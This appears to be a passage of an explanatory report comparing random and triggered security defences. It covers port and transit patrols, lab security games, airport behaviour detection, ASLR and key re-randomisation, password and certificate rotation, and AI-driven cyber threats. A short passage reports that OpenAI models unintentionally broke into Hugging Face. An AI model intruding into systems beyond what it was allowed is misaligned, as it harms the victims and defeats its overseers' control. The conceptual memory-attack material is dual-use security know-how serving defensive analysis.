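PROTECT assumes that λ is 1.5. In simulations, its odds did better than odds designed for a perfect attacker at every λ that An and colleagues thought reasonable, from 0.5 to 4. This advantage depends on attackers continuing to make mistakes. λ rises as an attacker learns, and in the zero-sum game that they simulated, no odds can do better against a perfect attacker than those designed for him. But An and colleagues also found that when crews didn't carry out the schedule exactly, PROTECT's odds did better at every λ tested, up to 6, which is a reason to keep them even if attackers learn. All these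 attackers were simulated, so the results don't show how long the advantage would last against people who learn.

An and colleagues compared the patrols scheduled by PROTECT with earlier ones planned by people. The old schedule had a clear weekly pattern, with very few patrols on one day and a peak on another, and the most valuable places did not consistently get the most visits. Under PROTECT, the quiet day disappeared and the valuable places got more visits all week. The U.S. Coast Guard says PROTECT eliminated the patterns, but the published charts don't fully support this. They leave out the scale for security reasons and count visits only by day of the week, so they wouldn't show a pattern in the order of stops.

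One PROTECT user asked whether the program was broken because it had never started a patrol at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. during a 60-day test. If the program draws one of 24 hours at random each day, the chance that a given hour never comes up in 60 days is (23/24)⁶⁰, or about 8 per cent, so on average about two of the 24 hours will be missing. A person drawing up a "random" schedule would probably have filled those gaps, making the patrols more predictable.

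The evidence on deterrence comes from a Coast Guard team that plays the part of terrorists. It judged that the patrols deterred attackers better after PROTECT than before, but An and colleagues give no figures. The same team had given the boat crews better guidance on how to patrol, so it was assessing a change it had helped to make, and nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the schedule. Crews also began to report illicit activity in the port, where there had been no documented reports before. They may have been in better places at better times, or they may have been looking harder.

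### Fare checks on a Los Angeles train line

Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, compared two kinds of random patrol schedule on the Blue Line of the Los Angeles Metro. Two officers checked tickets on 21 weekdays in the summer of 2013, usually for an hour or two a day. On 11 days they followed a schedule weighted by how many people used each train and station. On the other 10 they followed one that gave every possible move the same probability. The officers were not told which kind of schedule they were following.

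Officers could also leave the schedule if they thought another place would be more productive. They did this on eight of the ten days with equal odds and never with the weighted schedule, so the comparison is between weighted chance and plain chance corrected by human judgement. These are the averages for each half hour:

| Schedule | Passengers checked | Passengers caught without a valid ticket | Share caught |
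|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted random | 96.8 | 15.5 | 16.0% |
| Equal odds, adjusted by officers | 60.9 | 9.6 | 15.7% |

Officers on the weighted schedule caught 63 per cent more fare evaders, a statistically significant difference. Nearly all of the increase came from working in busier places, where they checked 59 per cent more people, rather than from surprising riders more often.

A fixed schedule that sent officers to the busiest stations every day might therefore have done as well or better for those 21 days. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues raise this possibility, which they didn't have time to test, and they expect that riders would eventually learn where the officers were. But riders also had no time to learn the odds of the random schedules. The trial is good evidence that knowing where people are helps, but it doesn't show whether unpredictability helps too.

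The trial showed that officers rarely finish a schedule as planned. They fell behind 34 times in 21 days, mostly because they had stopped to write a citation or help somebody. Each time, a phone app drew a new schedule starting from where they were. The researchers also simulated patrols that gave up after a delay instead of getting a new schedule. With a 5 per cent chance of delay for each action, the share of riders who found it worthwhile to evade the fare rose from 11 to 74 per cent.

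The same group ran two other tests on the Metro, which Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Security Games in the Field*, summarise. In a counter-terrorism exercise, 80 security staff protected ten stations, first for three hours with a schedule that people had made and then for three hours with one from the program. Every half hour, observers at the stations rated 12 statements about security from 0 to 5. They agreed more strongly with 11 of the 12 under the program's schedule. But the schedule made by people always came first, in the morning, so the staff had already had three hours of practice when the program's turn came. Nobody played a terrorist, so the ratings measure how secure the stations looked. (The number of teams is also unclear. The summary has 23, while a longer version of *Security Games in the Field* has 14.)

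In the other test, two pairs of officers patrolled for two hours on each of two days, using a schedule based on crime statistics. They wrote five citations and made two arrests. Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues say this validates their model of criminals, but they didn't compare the schedule with any other, so the test shows only that officers could follow the program's instructions.

### People defending against programs

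Laboratory games are much less realistic, but they allow proper control groups. Moisan and Gonzalez (2017), in *Security under Uncertainty*, recruited 927 Americans online and had each of them defend against a program for 100 rounds. In every round the participant chose whether to watch a network, and the program chose whether to attack it. (The instructions avoided these words and called the choices A and B.) The defender's average payoffs were:

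| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | 3 | −2 |
| Don't watch | −10 | 0 |

Some participants saw these numbers. Others learned that watching during an attack would win 10 points 65 per cent of the time and lose 10 otherwise. A third group faced the same gamble without knowing the odds. Everybody started with 200 points and earned about 88 cents on average for five minutes' work.

There were three kinds of attacker. One attacked at random half the time. Another also attacked at random, but with a probability of 2/15, which game theory recommends for these payoffs. It is called the minimax strategy because it minimises the most that the attacker can lose. The third, the adaptive attacker, estimated from the participant's past choices what he or she would probably do next and chose the best reply. This is how the defenders did:

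| Attacker | Average final score | Best expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Random, half the time | 156 | 250 |
| Adaptive | 132 | 395.5 |
| Random, minimax odds | 67 | 66.7 |

Defenders did slightly worse against the adaptive attacker than against the one that attacked half the time. The gap was about a fifth of a standard deviation, small by usual standards, and it disappeared when participants knew the payoffs exactly (163 versus 159). Uncertainty lowered scores mainly against the adaptive attacker. Against that attacker, participants who didn't know the odds of the gamble scored 107, 0.64 standard deviations worse than those who knew the payoffs.

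In Moisan and Gonzalez's experiment, the minimax attacker was the hardest of the three, and defenders scored about half as much against it as against the adaptive one. These results suggest the opposite of the paper's conclusions, which are that common randomised defences may be less effective than adaptive ones and that people can learn to exploit a minimax strategy. Nobody can exploit the minimax attacker on average, because when an attack comes with probability 2/15, watching and not watching both lose 4/3 of a point per round. The random attacker that did badly was the one that attacked with the wrong probability. The experiment also tested people as defenders, and people who attack may behave differently.

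The adaptive attacker could also be exploited. A defender who understood its rule perfectly could have nearly doubled her starting points by setting up a pattern and then breaking it. Few participants came close to that in 100 rounds, but an attacker with months to study an adaptive defence might do better. A minimax policy has no exploitable pattern, however long an attacker studies it.

The experiment also bears on a claim that Pita and colleagues use to justify ARMOR, that people are bad at behaving randomly. Most participants produced sequences with detectable patterns at some stage. But among those who faced the adaptive attacker and knew the payoffs, only 26 per cent failed a test of randomness in the first 50 rounds, compared with 63 per cent of those facing the attacker that attacked half the time. People seem to behave more randomly when an opponent punishes them for being predictable.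 A police scheduler doesn't get this feedback until someone who has learned his routine attacks.

### People attacking programs

In an experiment by Kiekintveld, Gonzalez and colleagues, people played attackers against a program that placed honeypots, fake machines meant to attract intruders. Over many rounds, participants tried to learn which machines were safe to attack. *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior in MAB* describes the three defenders. One used the same honeypots in every round, another drew them at random with fixed odds from game theory, and the third, a triggered defense, changed them in response to the participant's moves.

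Kiekintveld and Gonzalez report that participants had the most difficulty learning against the third defence, the reactive one. This is the best laboratory evidence here in favour of responding to behaviour, but it concerns how well people learned rather than how much they stole. The difference matters because good fixed odds protect a network even from an attacker who has learned them. The result also doesn't show whether the reactive defence would keep its advantage against an attacker who worked out its rule and deliberately made misleading moves.

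### Officers who watch for suspicious behaviour

All of these random schedules can run without anyone judging who looks dangerous. From the mid-2000s, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also tried a triggered response that relied on such judgements. Specially trained officers watched airport queues for signs of stress, fear or deception, and sent passengers who showed enough of them for extra screening.

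The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the scheme several times. In 2010 it reported that officers had referred about 152,000 passengers in a little over four years, leading to 1,083 arrests, or about seven per thousand referrals. Many of the arrests were for immigration offences, outstanding warrants or false documents. The GAO also found that at least 16 people later linked to terrorist plots had passed through airports using the scheme, at least 23 times in total. The missed-detection rate can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody knows whether an officer was watching these people or whether they showed any signs.

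In 2013 the GAO recommended that the TSA limit its spending on behaviour detection. The GAO cited reviews of more than 400 studies, which found that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. The TSA's parent department rejected the recommendation based on its own 2011 study, in which behaviour detection was about nine times as likely as random selection to find a high-risk traveller.

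That study made the right comparison, but the GAO considered its results inconclusive. One problem was that the officers knew which passengers had been picked at random, so they may have examined those passengers less closely. The study's "high-risk" category also included people with false documents or prohibited items. An officer who is good at noticing nervous smugglers might still miss a calm terrorist. In 2017 the GAO reviewed the evidence for the TSA's revised list of 36 signs and found no valid support for 28 of them.

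Even if the signs were valid, a group could probe the officers in the way that Chakrabarti and Strauss described for computer profiling.

### Rare attacks and missing comparisons

Suppose an airport can expect an average of one serious attack every five years. If it introduces a new defence that has no effect, it still has a 37 per cent chance of going five years without an attack. That chance falls to 5 per cent over 15 years. But even if the defence halved the rate of attacks, the airport would have only a 22 per cent chance of going 15 years without one. A single airport or harbour therefore can't use its attack record to find out whether its schedule works, so researchers have had to rely on counts of guns and tickets, and on people's opinions.

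Pooling many sites and adding a control group would both help. Taylor and colleagues consider it impractical or even unethical to switch a security system on and off for an experiment. They suggest comparing the number of suspects caught at checkpoints with the number caught by other methods over the same period. If only the checkpoint number rose after ARMOR was introduced, the schedule would be a likely cause, but so would the extra checkpoints. The police treated those figures as sensitive and did not release them.

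Laboratory volunteers can't replace real attackers in studies of deterrence. They stand to lose a few cents, finish in minutes and have to play. A real attacker may watch for months, choose another target or give up, and deterrence depends on those choices.

Independent evaluation is also scarce. Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California developed ARMOR, PROTECT and the transit schedules, and he co-wrote the main studies of all three. Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016) reports that ARMOR later moved to a company run by his former students.

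Fare evasion offers the best chance of a clearer answer because it happens every day. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues propose a trial lasting about a year, long enough for riders to react. If officers patrolled one line on a weighted random schedule and the busiest stations of a similar line on a fixed one, the fixed schedule might well catch more people in the first few weeks. If unpredictability matters, evasion on the line with the fixed schedule should then rise as regular passengers learn where the officers stand.

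## Records of deployed computer systems

Each time a modern phone or laptop starts a program, it puts the program's code and data at random positions in memory. This defence, called address space layout randomisation (ASLR), first appeared in about 2000 as an addition to Linux, and attackers have been studying it since. Microsoft has included it in Windows since 2007. People have been changing passwords and website certificates for even longer, both on a schedule and in response to threats.

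### Guessing where code is in memory

Suppose a program on the file server sets aside space for a user name of 100 characters but doesn't check the length. An attacker can send 200 characters, and the extra ones overwrite whatever comes next in memory. That may include the address of the instruction the program will run after finishing its current task. The attacker replaces this with the address of useful code, such as a library function that runs commands. Without ASLR, that address is the same on every machine, so he can look it up in his own copy of the program. With ASLR, he has to guess, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program.

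How long this takes depends on the number of possible positions. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, by Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, describes an attack by Shacham and colleagues on the Apache web server, running on a 32-bit system with 65,536 possible positions for its shared libraries. The attack took 216 seconds on average, or about 150 guesses a second, since an attacker has to try half the positions on average.

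Later 64-bit systems have room for more positions. Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues (2014), in *On the Challenges of Effective Movement*, give the amount of randomness in each region of memory on 64-bit Linux at the time. At Shacham and colleagues' speed, the average guessing times would be:

| Region the attacker must find | Bits of randomness | Possible positions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
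| Shared libraries, 32-bit system | 16 | 65,536 | 3.6 minutes |
| Heap (memory requested while running), 64-bit | 13 | 8,192 | 27 seconds |
| Stack (record of unfinished tasks), 64-bit | 22 | 4.2 million | 3.8 hours |
| Shared libraries, 64-bit | 28 | 268 million | 10 days |

An attacker can often shorten the search by putting a long run of harmless instructions in front of his code, so that landing anywhere in the run leads to the code. A run of 127 bytes removes up to seven bits of randomness, which makes the search up to 128 times as fast. On a web page, he can also use a script to fill much of the browser's memory with copies of his code. Evans and colleagues report that a well-made attack of this kind often works on the first attempt.

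When the attacker does have to guess, his wrong guesses crash the program and can reveal the attack. Without ASLR, his attack might work at once and raise no alarm, but with it he has to crash the 32-bit server about 33,000 times on average, which anybody watching ought to notice. If the company's software stops restarting the program after a thousand crashes, his chance of success is 1.5 per cent on the 32-bit system and about one in 270,000 on the 64-bit one if he needs to find the libraries. The random layout therefore adds a warning sign to an attack that previously had none, and a triggered response can use it. The attacker can still shut the program down by crashing it on purpose, but Evans and colleagues consider that less harmful than a break-in.

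### What repeated re-randomising adds

ASLR chooses a layout when a program starts and keeps it until the program stops, which on a server may be months later. Choosing a new layout more often adds little protection against guessing. An attacker facing a fixed layout can rule out each wrong guess, so he needs on average about half as many guesses as there are positions. If the layout changes after every guess, he can't rule anything out, and the average rises to the full number of positions. Re-randomising therefore at most doubles the average attack time, from 216 seconds to 432 in the Apache example.

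Evans and colleagues found no benefit against two other kinds of attack. The first kind avoids whatever the defence randomises. For instance, an attacker can get a website's database to run a command, which works wherever the code is in memory. In the second kind, the attacker gets the program to apply the secret transformation to his input, so he doesn't need to know the secret.

Re-randomising helps much more when the attacker has to work out a secret piece by piece. Some defences encode a program's instructions with a secret key, so code an attacker inserts turns into nonsense. A four-byte key has about 4.3 billion possible values. But Sovarel and colleagues found a way to test part of the key at a time, and an attacker who can test single bytes needs at most 256 probes for each, or 1,024 in all. If the key changes before the attacker finishes, he has to start again.

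Evans and colleagues model this by counting the ways in which four searches can all finish within m probes, where m is the number of probes between key changes. For m up to 256, the chance of finding the whole key in one interval simplifies to

C(m, 4) / 256⁴,

where C(m, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items out of m. These results follow from their model, at 150 probes a second:

| New key after | Chance of success within 1,024 probes | Time until the chance reaches 90% |
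|---|---|---|
| Never | Certain | 5 seconds |
| 100 probes | 1 in 110 | 28 minutes |
| 50 probes | 1 in 930 | 4 hours |
| 25 probes | 1 in 8,300 | 1.5 days |
| 4 probes | 1 in 17 million | 8 years |

Evans and colleagues call re-randomising every 50 or 100 probes ineffective because the attacker's chance of success soon passes 90 per cent. That is fair if the attacker can probe the server without limit. But if the server stops after a thousand crashes, changing the key every 100 probes reduces the attacker's chance from near certainty to less than 1 per cent. A limit on tries makes a random defence much more valuable, as it does with repeated jailbreak attempts.

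Evans and colleagues cite a test in which changing the key every tenth of a second, or about every 15 probes at this probing speed, slowed programs by 14 per cent on average. They suggest changing the key after events such as a crash, a suspicious message or the opening of a file. But a skilled attacker might find a probe that sets off none of these triggers, so the researchers favour also changing the key on a timer.

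### Leaked addresses

A more serious problem for ASLR is that programs can leak their own memory addresses. Some functions for copying text leave out the character that marks its end if the text is too long. When the program later displays the text, it also displays what follows in memory, which may include an address. Systems usually load shared libraries in a fixed order and at fixed distances from one another, so an attacker who learns one library's address can calculate the others. A single leak can therefore remove all 28 bits of randomness and save the attacker the ten days of guessing.

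Hobson and colleagues use three tests to explain such failures:

- **Coverage:** does the defence move everything the attacker could use?
- **Unpredictability:** are there enough possible positions?
- **Timeliness:** does the defence move things after the attacker has learned where they are and before he can act on it?

They treat coverage as all or nothing. Let D be the part of the system that moves and S the part that stays still. A defence has full coverage only if S alone is not enough for an attack and the mutual information I(D; S) is zero, meaning that S gives no information about the position of D. Moving 80 per cent of a program's code is therefore no protection if the other 20 per cent is enough for an attack. ASLR often failed this test. Many Linux programs of the time left their main body at a fixed address, which gave attackers enough code to work with. On Windows, some widely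 used libraries lacked the setting that allows randomisation, and attackers concentrated on those.

Entropy measures only unpredictability. By the usual calculation, a layout with 28 bits of entropy still has 28 bits after a leak, even though the attacker now knows where everything is.

Timeliness is the hardest test to pass, because an attacker who only watches gives the defender nothing to detect. If an attack takes time T after the attacker's last observation at time t₀, Hobson and colleagues require that

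I(D at t₀ + T; D at τ) = 0 for every τ ≤ t₀,

so that nothing he has seen helps him by the time his attack arrives. A timer can't guarantee this. One earlier system could choose a new layout every second, but a remote attacker can obtain a leaked address and use it in less time than that. If he needs a fifth of a second and starts at an arbitrary moment, he finishes before the next change 80 per cent of the time.

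Bigelow, Hobson and colleagues (2015), in *Timely Rerandomization for Mitigating Memory Disclosures*, found a better moment for the change. An outside attacker can learn an address only from something the program sends out, and he can use it only through something the program takes in. Their prototype, TASR, works as follows:

1. When the program produces any output, such as a network message or a line in a file, the operating system sets a flag.
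2. When the program next asks for input, the operating system checks the flag.
3. If the flag is set, the system moves the program's code to a new random position, corrects every reference to the old one and clears the flag.
4. The program then reads the input, which may contain an attack based on the old address.

TASR makes random changes in response to a trigger, but the trigger isn't evidence of an attack. Bigelow and colleagues assume that they can't detect a leak and probably don't know that the flaw exists, so they treat every output as a possible leak. As an alarm, this would have a missed-detection rate of zero for the leaks it covers and a false-alarm rate of nearly 100 per cent. It is practical only because the response slows programs so little that almost nobody notices. TASR slowed a standard set of test programs by 2.1 per cent on average and 10.1 per cent at most. Those programs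 are designed to measure processor speed, so they spend most of their time calculating. A busy web server, which alternates constantly between input and output, might slow down more.

Moving a program each time it produces output also avoids unnecessary work. A program that calculates for an hour without communicating does not move during that time, whereas a one-second timer would move it 3,600 times.

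TASR moves code but not data, so it doesn't stop an attacker who only alters data. It also doesn't stop one who changes only the last part of an address, because that works wherever the code is. A malicious script running inside a browser can read an address and use it without any output leaving the program, so the trigger never goes off. Evans and colleagues had warned about this kind of evasion. TASR also requires programs to be written in C, and developers have to recompile them.

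Attackers responded to ASLR by searching for leaked memory addresses, filling memory with copies of their code and looking for programs that still loaded at fixed addresses, all of which takes extra work. Hobson and colleagues conclude that ASLR has made attacks significantly harder, which is a reasonable inference from that extra work. The conclusion doesn't rest on a count of prevented break-ins, since a failed attempt often looks like any other crash.

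### Passwords and certificates

For decades, many organisations made their staff choose a new password every 60 or 90 days. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (July 2025) forbid the services they cover from requiring periodic changes, which the previous version had only advised against. These services must, however, force a change if there is evidence that somebody has compromised the password.

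The usual reason is that people choose predictable replacements. Intercede, which sells log-in technology, says that users forced to change a password tend to add a number or symbol to the old one, and attackers can easily guess the result. It attributes this to research without citing a particular study.

A rough calculation shows that predictable replacement passwords could triple the time a thief keeps access. If passwords expire every 90 days and he steals one at an arbitrary moment, he can use it for 45 days on average. If he can work out each new password from the previous one half the time, he keeps access for another 90 days on average, or 135 in all. In the models of regular resets, each reset removes the attacker, but a password change doesn't remove him if he can guess the new password from the old one.

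Dropping scheduled password changes makes a service more dependent on noticing thefts. NIST requires services to reject a new password if it appears on a list of common and stolen ones. But this check happens when somebody sets or changes a password, so it doesn't catch one stolen a year later. If the password never expires, a thief whom nobody notices can keep using it indefinitely. NIST requires other protections that partly make up for this, including a limit on failed log-ins and a minimum of 15 characters for a password used without a second proof of identity.

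Website certificates are moving in the opposite direction. A certificate is a file that proves to a browser that a website owns its name. It contains the public half of a pair of keys and the signature of a company that the browser trusts. A thief who steals the secret half can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, unless the issuer revokes it first and the browser detects the revocation.

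In April 2025 an association of certificate issuers and browser makers voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of certificates in stages. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) passed with 25 issuers in favour and five abstaining, and all four participating browser makers (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported it. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) lists the dates:

| From | Maximum lifetime | Average time left if a thief steals the key at an arbitrary moment |
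|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 24 days |

The last column assumes that nobody revokes the certificate and that the site's owner creates a new key with every certificate. The ballot limits the age of certificates, not keys, so an owner who renews a certificate with the same key gives the thief another 47 days.

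The CA/Browser Forum is shortening certificate lifetimes partly because a certificate that is accurate when the issuer signs it may become wrong later, for instance when a domain name changes hands. For the same reason, by 2029 issuers will have to check again who controls a domain if their last check is more than ten days old. The Forum also says that shorter lifetimes limit the harm from certificates that an issuer should never have signed and make it easier to replace a weak algorithm quickly.

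Another reason is that the triggered alternative, revocation, works badly. Issuers must revoke a certificate within 24 hours in certain cases, but the Forum acknowledges that this doesn't happen consistently, even when everyone knows which certificates are affected. Browsers then have to look up whether a certificate is still valid, which takes time and may fail. According to DigiCert, a large issuer, browsers often ignore the revocation system altogether. An expiry date needs no lookup, because the browser reads it from the certificate. In 2023 the Forum approved certificates so short-lived that issuers don't have to support revocation for them. DigiCert gives their limit as seven days.

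These two rules are consistent. People have to think of and remember new passwords, while software can create a new key unrelated to the old one. A service can block a stolen password as soon as it learns of the theft, but a certificate issuer depends on millions of browsers to reject a compromised certificate. Scheduled changes therefore make sense for certificates, because they are easy and effective and the triggered response is unreliable. For passwords, scheduled changes are burdensome and often achieve little.

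Most of the evidence behind both rules is about these mechanisms. The Forum cites research on outdated certificates but no trial in which shorter lifetimes reduced attacks. The two rules also allow a comparison only between triggered and scheduled changes, because neither involves random timing. Every certificate displays its expiry date, so a thief knows when a stolen one will expire. The site's owner could replace it at a random earlier time, since 47 days is only a maximum, but these rules provide no evidence about whether that would help.

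### Faster intruders and slower defenders

A triggered response works only if the defender finishes before the intruder does. Suppose an intruder needs A hours on average to reach what he wants, and the defender needs D hours on average to notice him and remove him. If both times are memoryless and unrelated, the defender wins with probability

A / (A + D).

If an intruder needs one hour and the defender needs ten, the defender stops one intrusion in 11. If AI tools halve the intruder's time, the defender stops one in 21, and must halve her own time to stop one in 11 again. A server that resets itself at random, once a day on average, stops one in 25 of the slower intrusions before they finish and one in 49 of the faster ones.

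Governments and companies expect intruders to speed up. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI-assisted attacks could be months away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The statement urged executives to make sure their controls would work during a real incident. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that two months later more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare. These warnings are forecasts by well-informed parties, some of which sell defences, and don't measure A or D.

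An accident in July 2026 provides more direct evidence about delay. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though no one at OpenAI intended this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, so even a company with direct control of the attacking system was too slow. One incident can't establish how often this happens or how long a typical defender takes to react.

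Even a large collection of incident reports would give a misleading picture of D, because a report exists only if somebody noticed the intrusion. Suppose defenders discover 60 of 100 intrusions, and the median time to discovery among those 60 is ten days. The median for all 100 is the time by which defenders have discovered 50 of them, which is about 26 days if discovery times among the 60 follow the memoryless pattern. If defenders discover fewer than half of all intrusions, the full set has no finite median, even if the published median is short.

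Better detection can also make the record look worse. If a company finds ten intrusions a year, each after five days, its average detection time is five days. If a new monitoring tool also uncovers two intruders who have been there for 300 days, the average rises to 54 days, although the company is now safer.

Published figures for intrusion speed have a similar bias. Investigators can time an intrusion only if the intruder left enough traces, and many of the figures come from firms that see only the victims who hired them. A careful intruder who moves slowly and deletes logs may never appear in the figures, so recorded intrusions may be faster and clumsier than those that go unrecorded.

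Such records also make triggered responses look more effective than random ones. Staff write a report when an alarm leads them to remove an intruder, but not when a random rebuild removes one nobody had noticed, so the rebuild looks like wasted effort. A company could correct for this by copying machines before it rebuilds them and examining some of the copies. If it rebuilds 1,000 machines a year, examines 100 copies chosen at random and finds intruders in three, it can estimate that about 30 of its rebuilds removed an intruder. The estimate would still leave out any intruders the examiners couldn't recognise.

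### A warning that names no algorithm

On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the US agency that sets security rules for classified networks, and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They named no algorithm, so defenders had to respond with little information. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the NSA separately told owners of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

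Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws have always existed in the underlying mathematics, and they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods. They had planned to move their own systems several years from then, but will now do so in the first half of 2027.

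*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected the conclusions of outsiders who tried to work out which algorithms were affected. The head of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two methods behind most web encryption. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might be an attack that ordinary computers could carry out on 256-bit elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was broken, though cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do.

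The warning resembles the alarm in the patrolling game that identifies the wing of a building but not the room. Here, though, the defender doesn't have to choose between the two suspected methods, because the post-quantum standards replace both. She needs the name of the algorithm mainly to decide which systems to change first.

Governments and companies were already planning this move because of quantum computers, so if the new weaknesses turn out to be minor, acting on such a vague warning will have wasted only the extra expense of hurrying, though that could be large. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000, and points out that important systems can fail while engineers are changing them. The NSA recommends isolating and monitoring systems that owners can't fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen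 defenses*.

Anthropic and OpenAI know the details of the weaknesses, so outsiders can learn something from their new deadline. The companies gave up several years of preparation time, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought the weaknesses were harmless. However, they also have other reasons to move quickly, including the rapid progress of the models they are testing.

Random changes would not have protected anyone from these weaknesses. A company that replaces its keys at random moments still uses the same mathematics, so in Hobson and colleagues' terms the defence fails on coverage. Alternating at random between old and new methods would protect only the messages that happened to use the new ones. The threat stayed unknown from the time the algorithms came into use until researchers found it through deliberate testing.

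Shorter certificate lifetimes should help with replacing a weak algorithm. Once issuers stop using it, the last certificates that depend on it expire within 200 days under the current limit, compared with up to 398 days before March 2026. The limit for 2029 will shorten this to 47 days. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability to switch algorithms quickly as a better measure of readiness than trust in any one algorithm. Automating and practising scheduled changes makes a later triggered change faster.

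At most a few organisations can say whether anyone has already exploited the weaknesses. An eavesdropper who copies encrypted messages and decrypts them on his own computer leaves no trace on the victim's network, so incident records would not show the attack. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A company that switches in June 2027 instead of June 2030 protects three more years of messages, but it can't protect copies others made before the switch.
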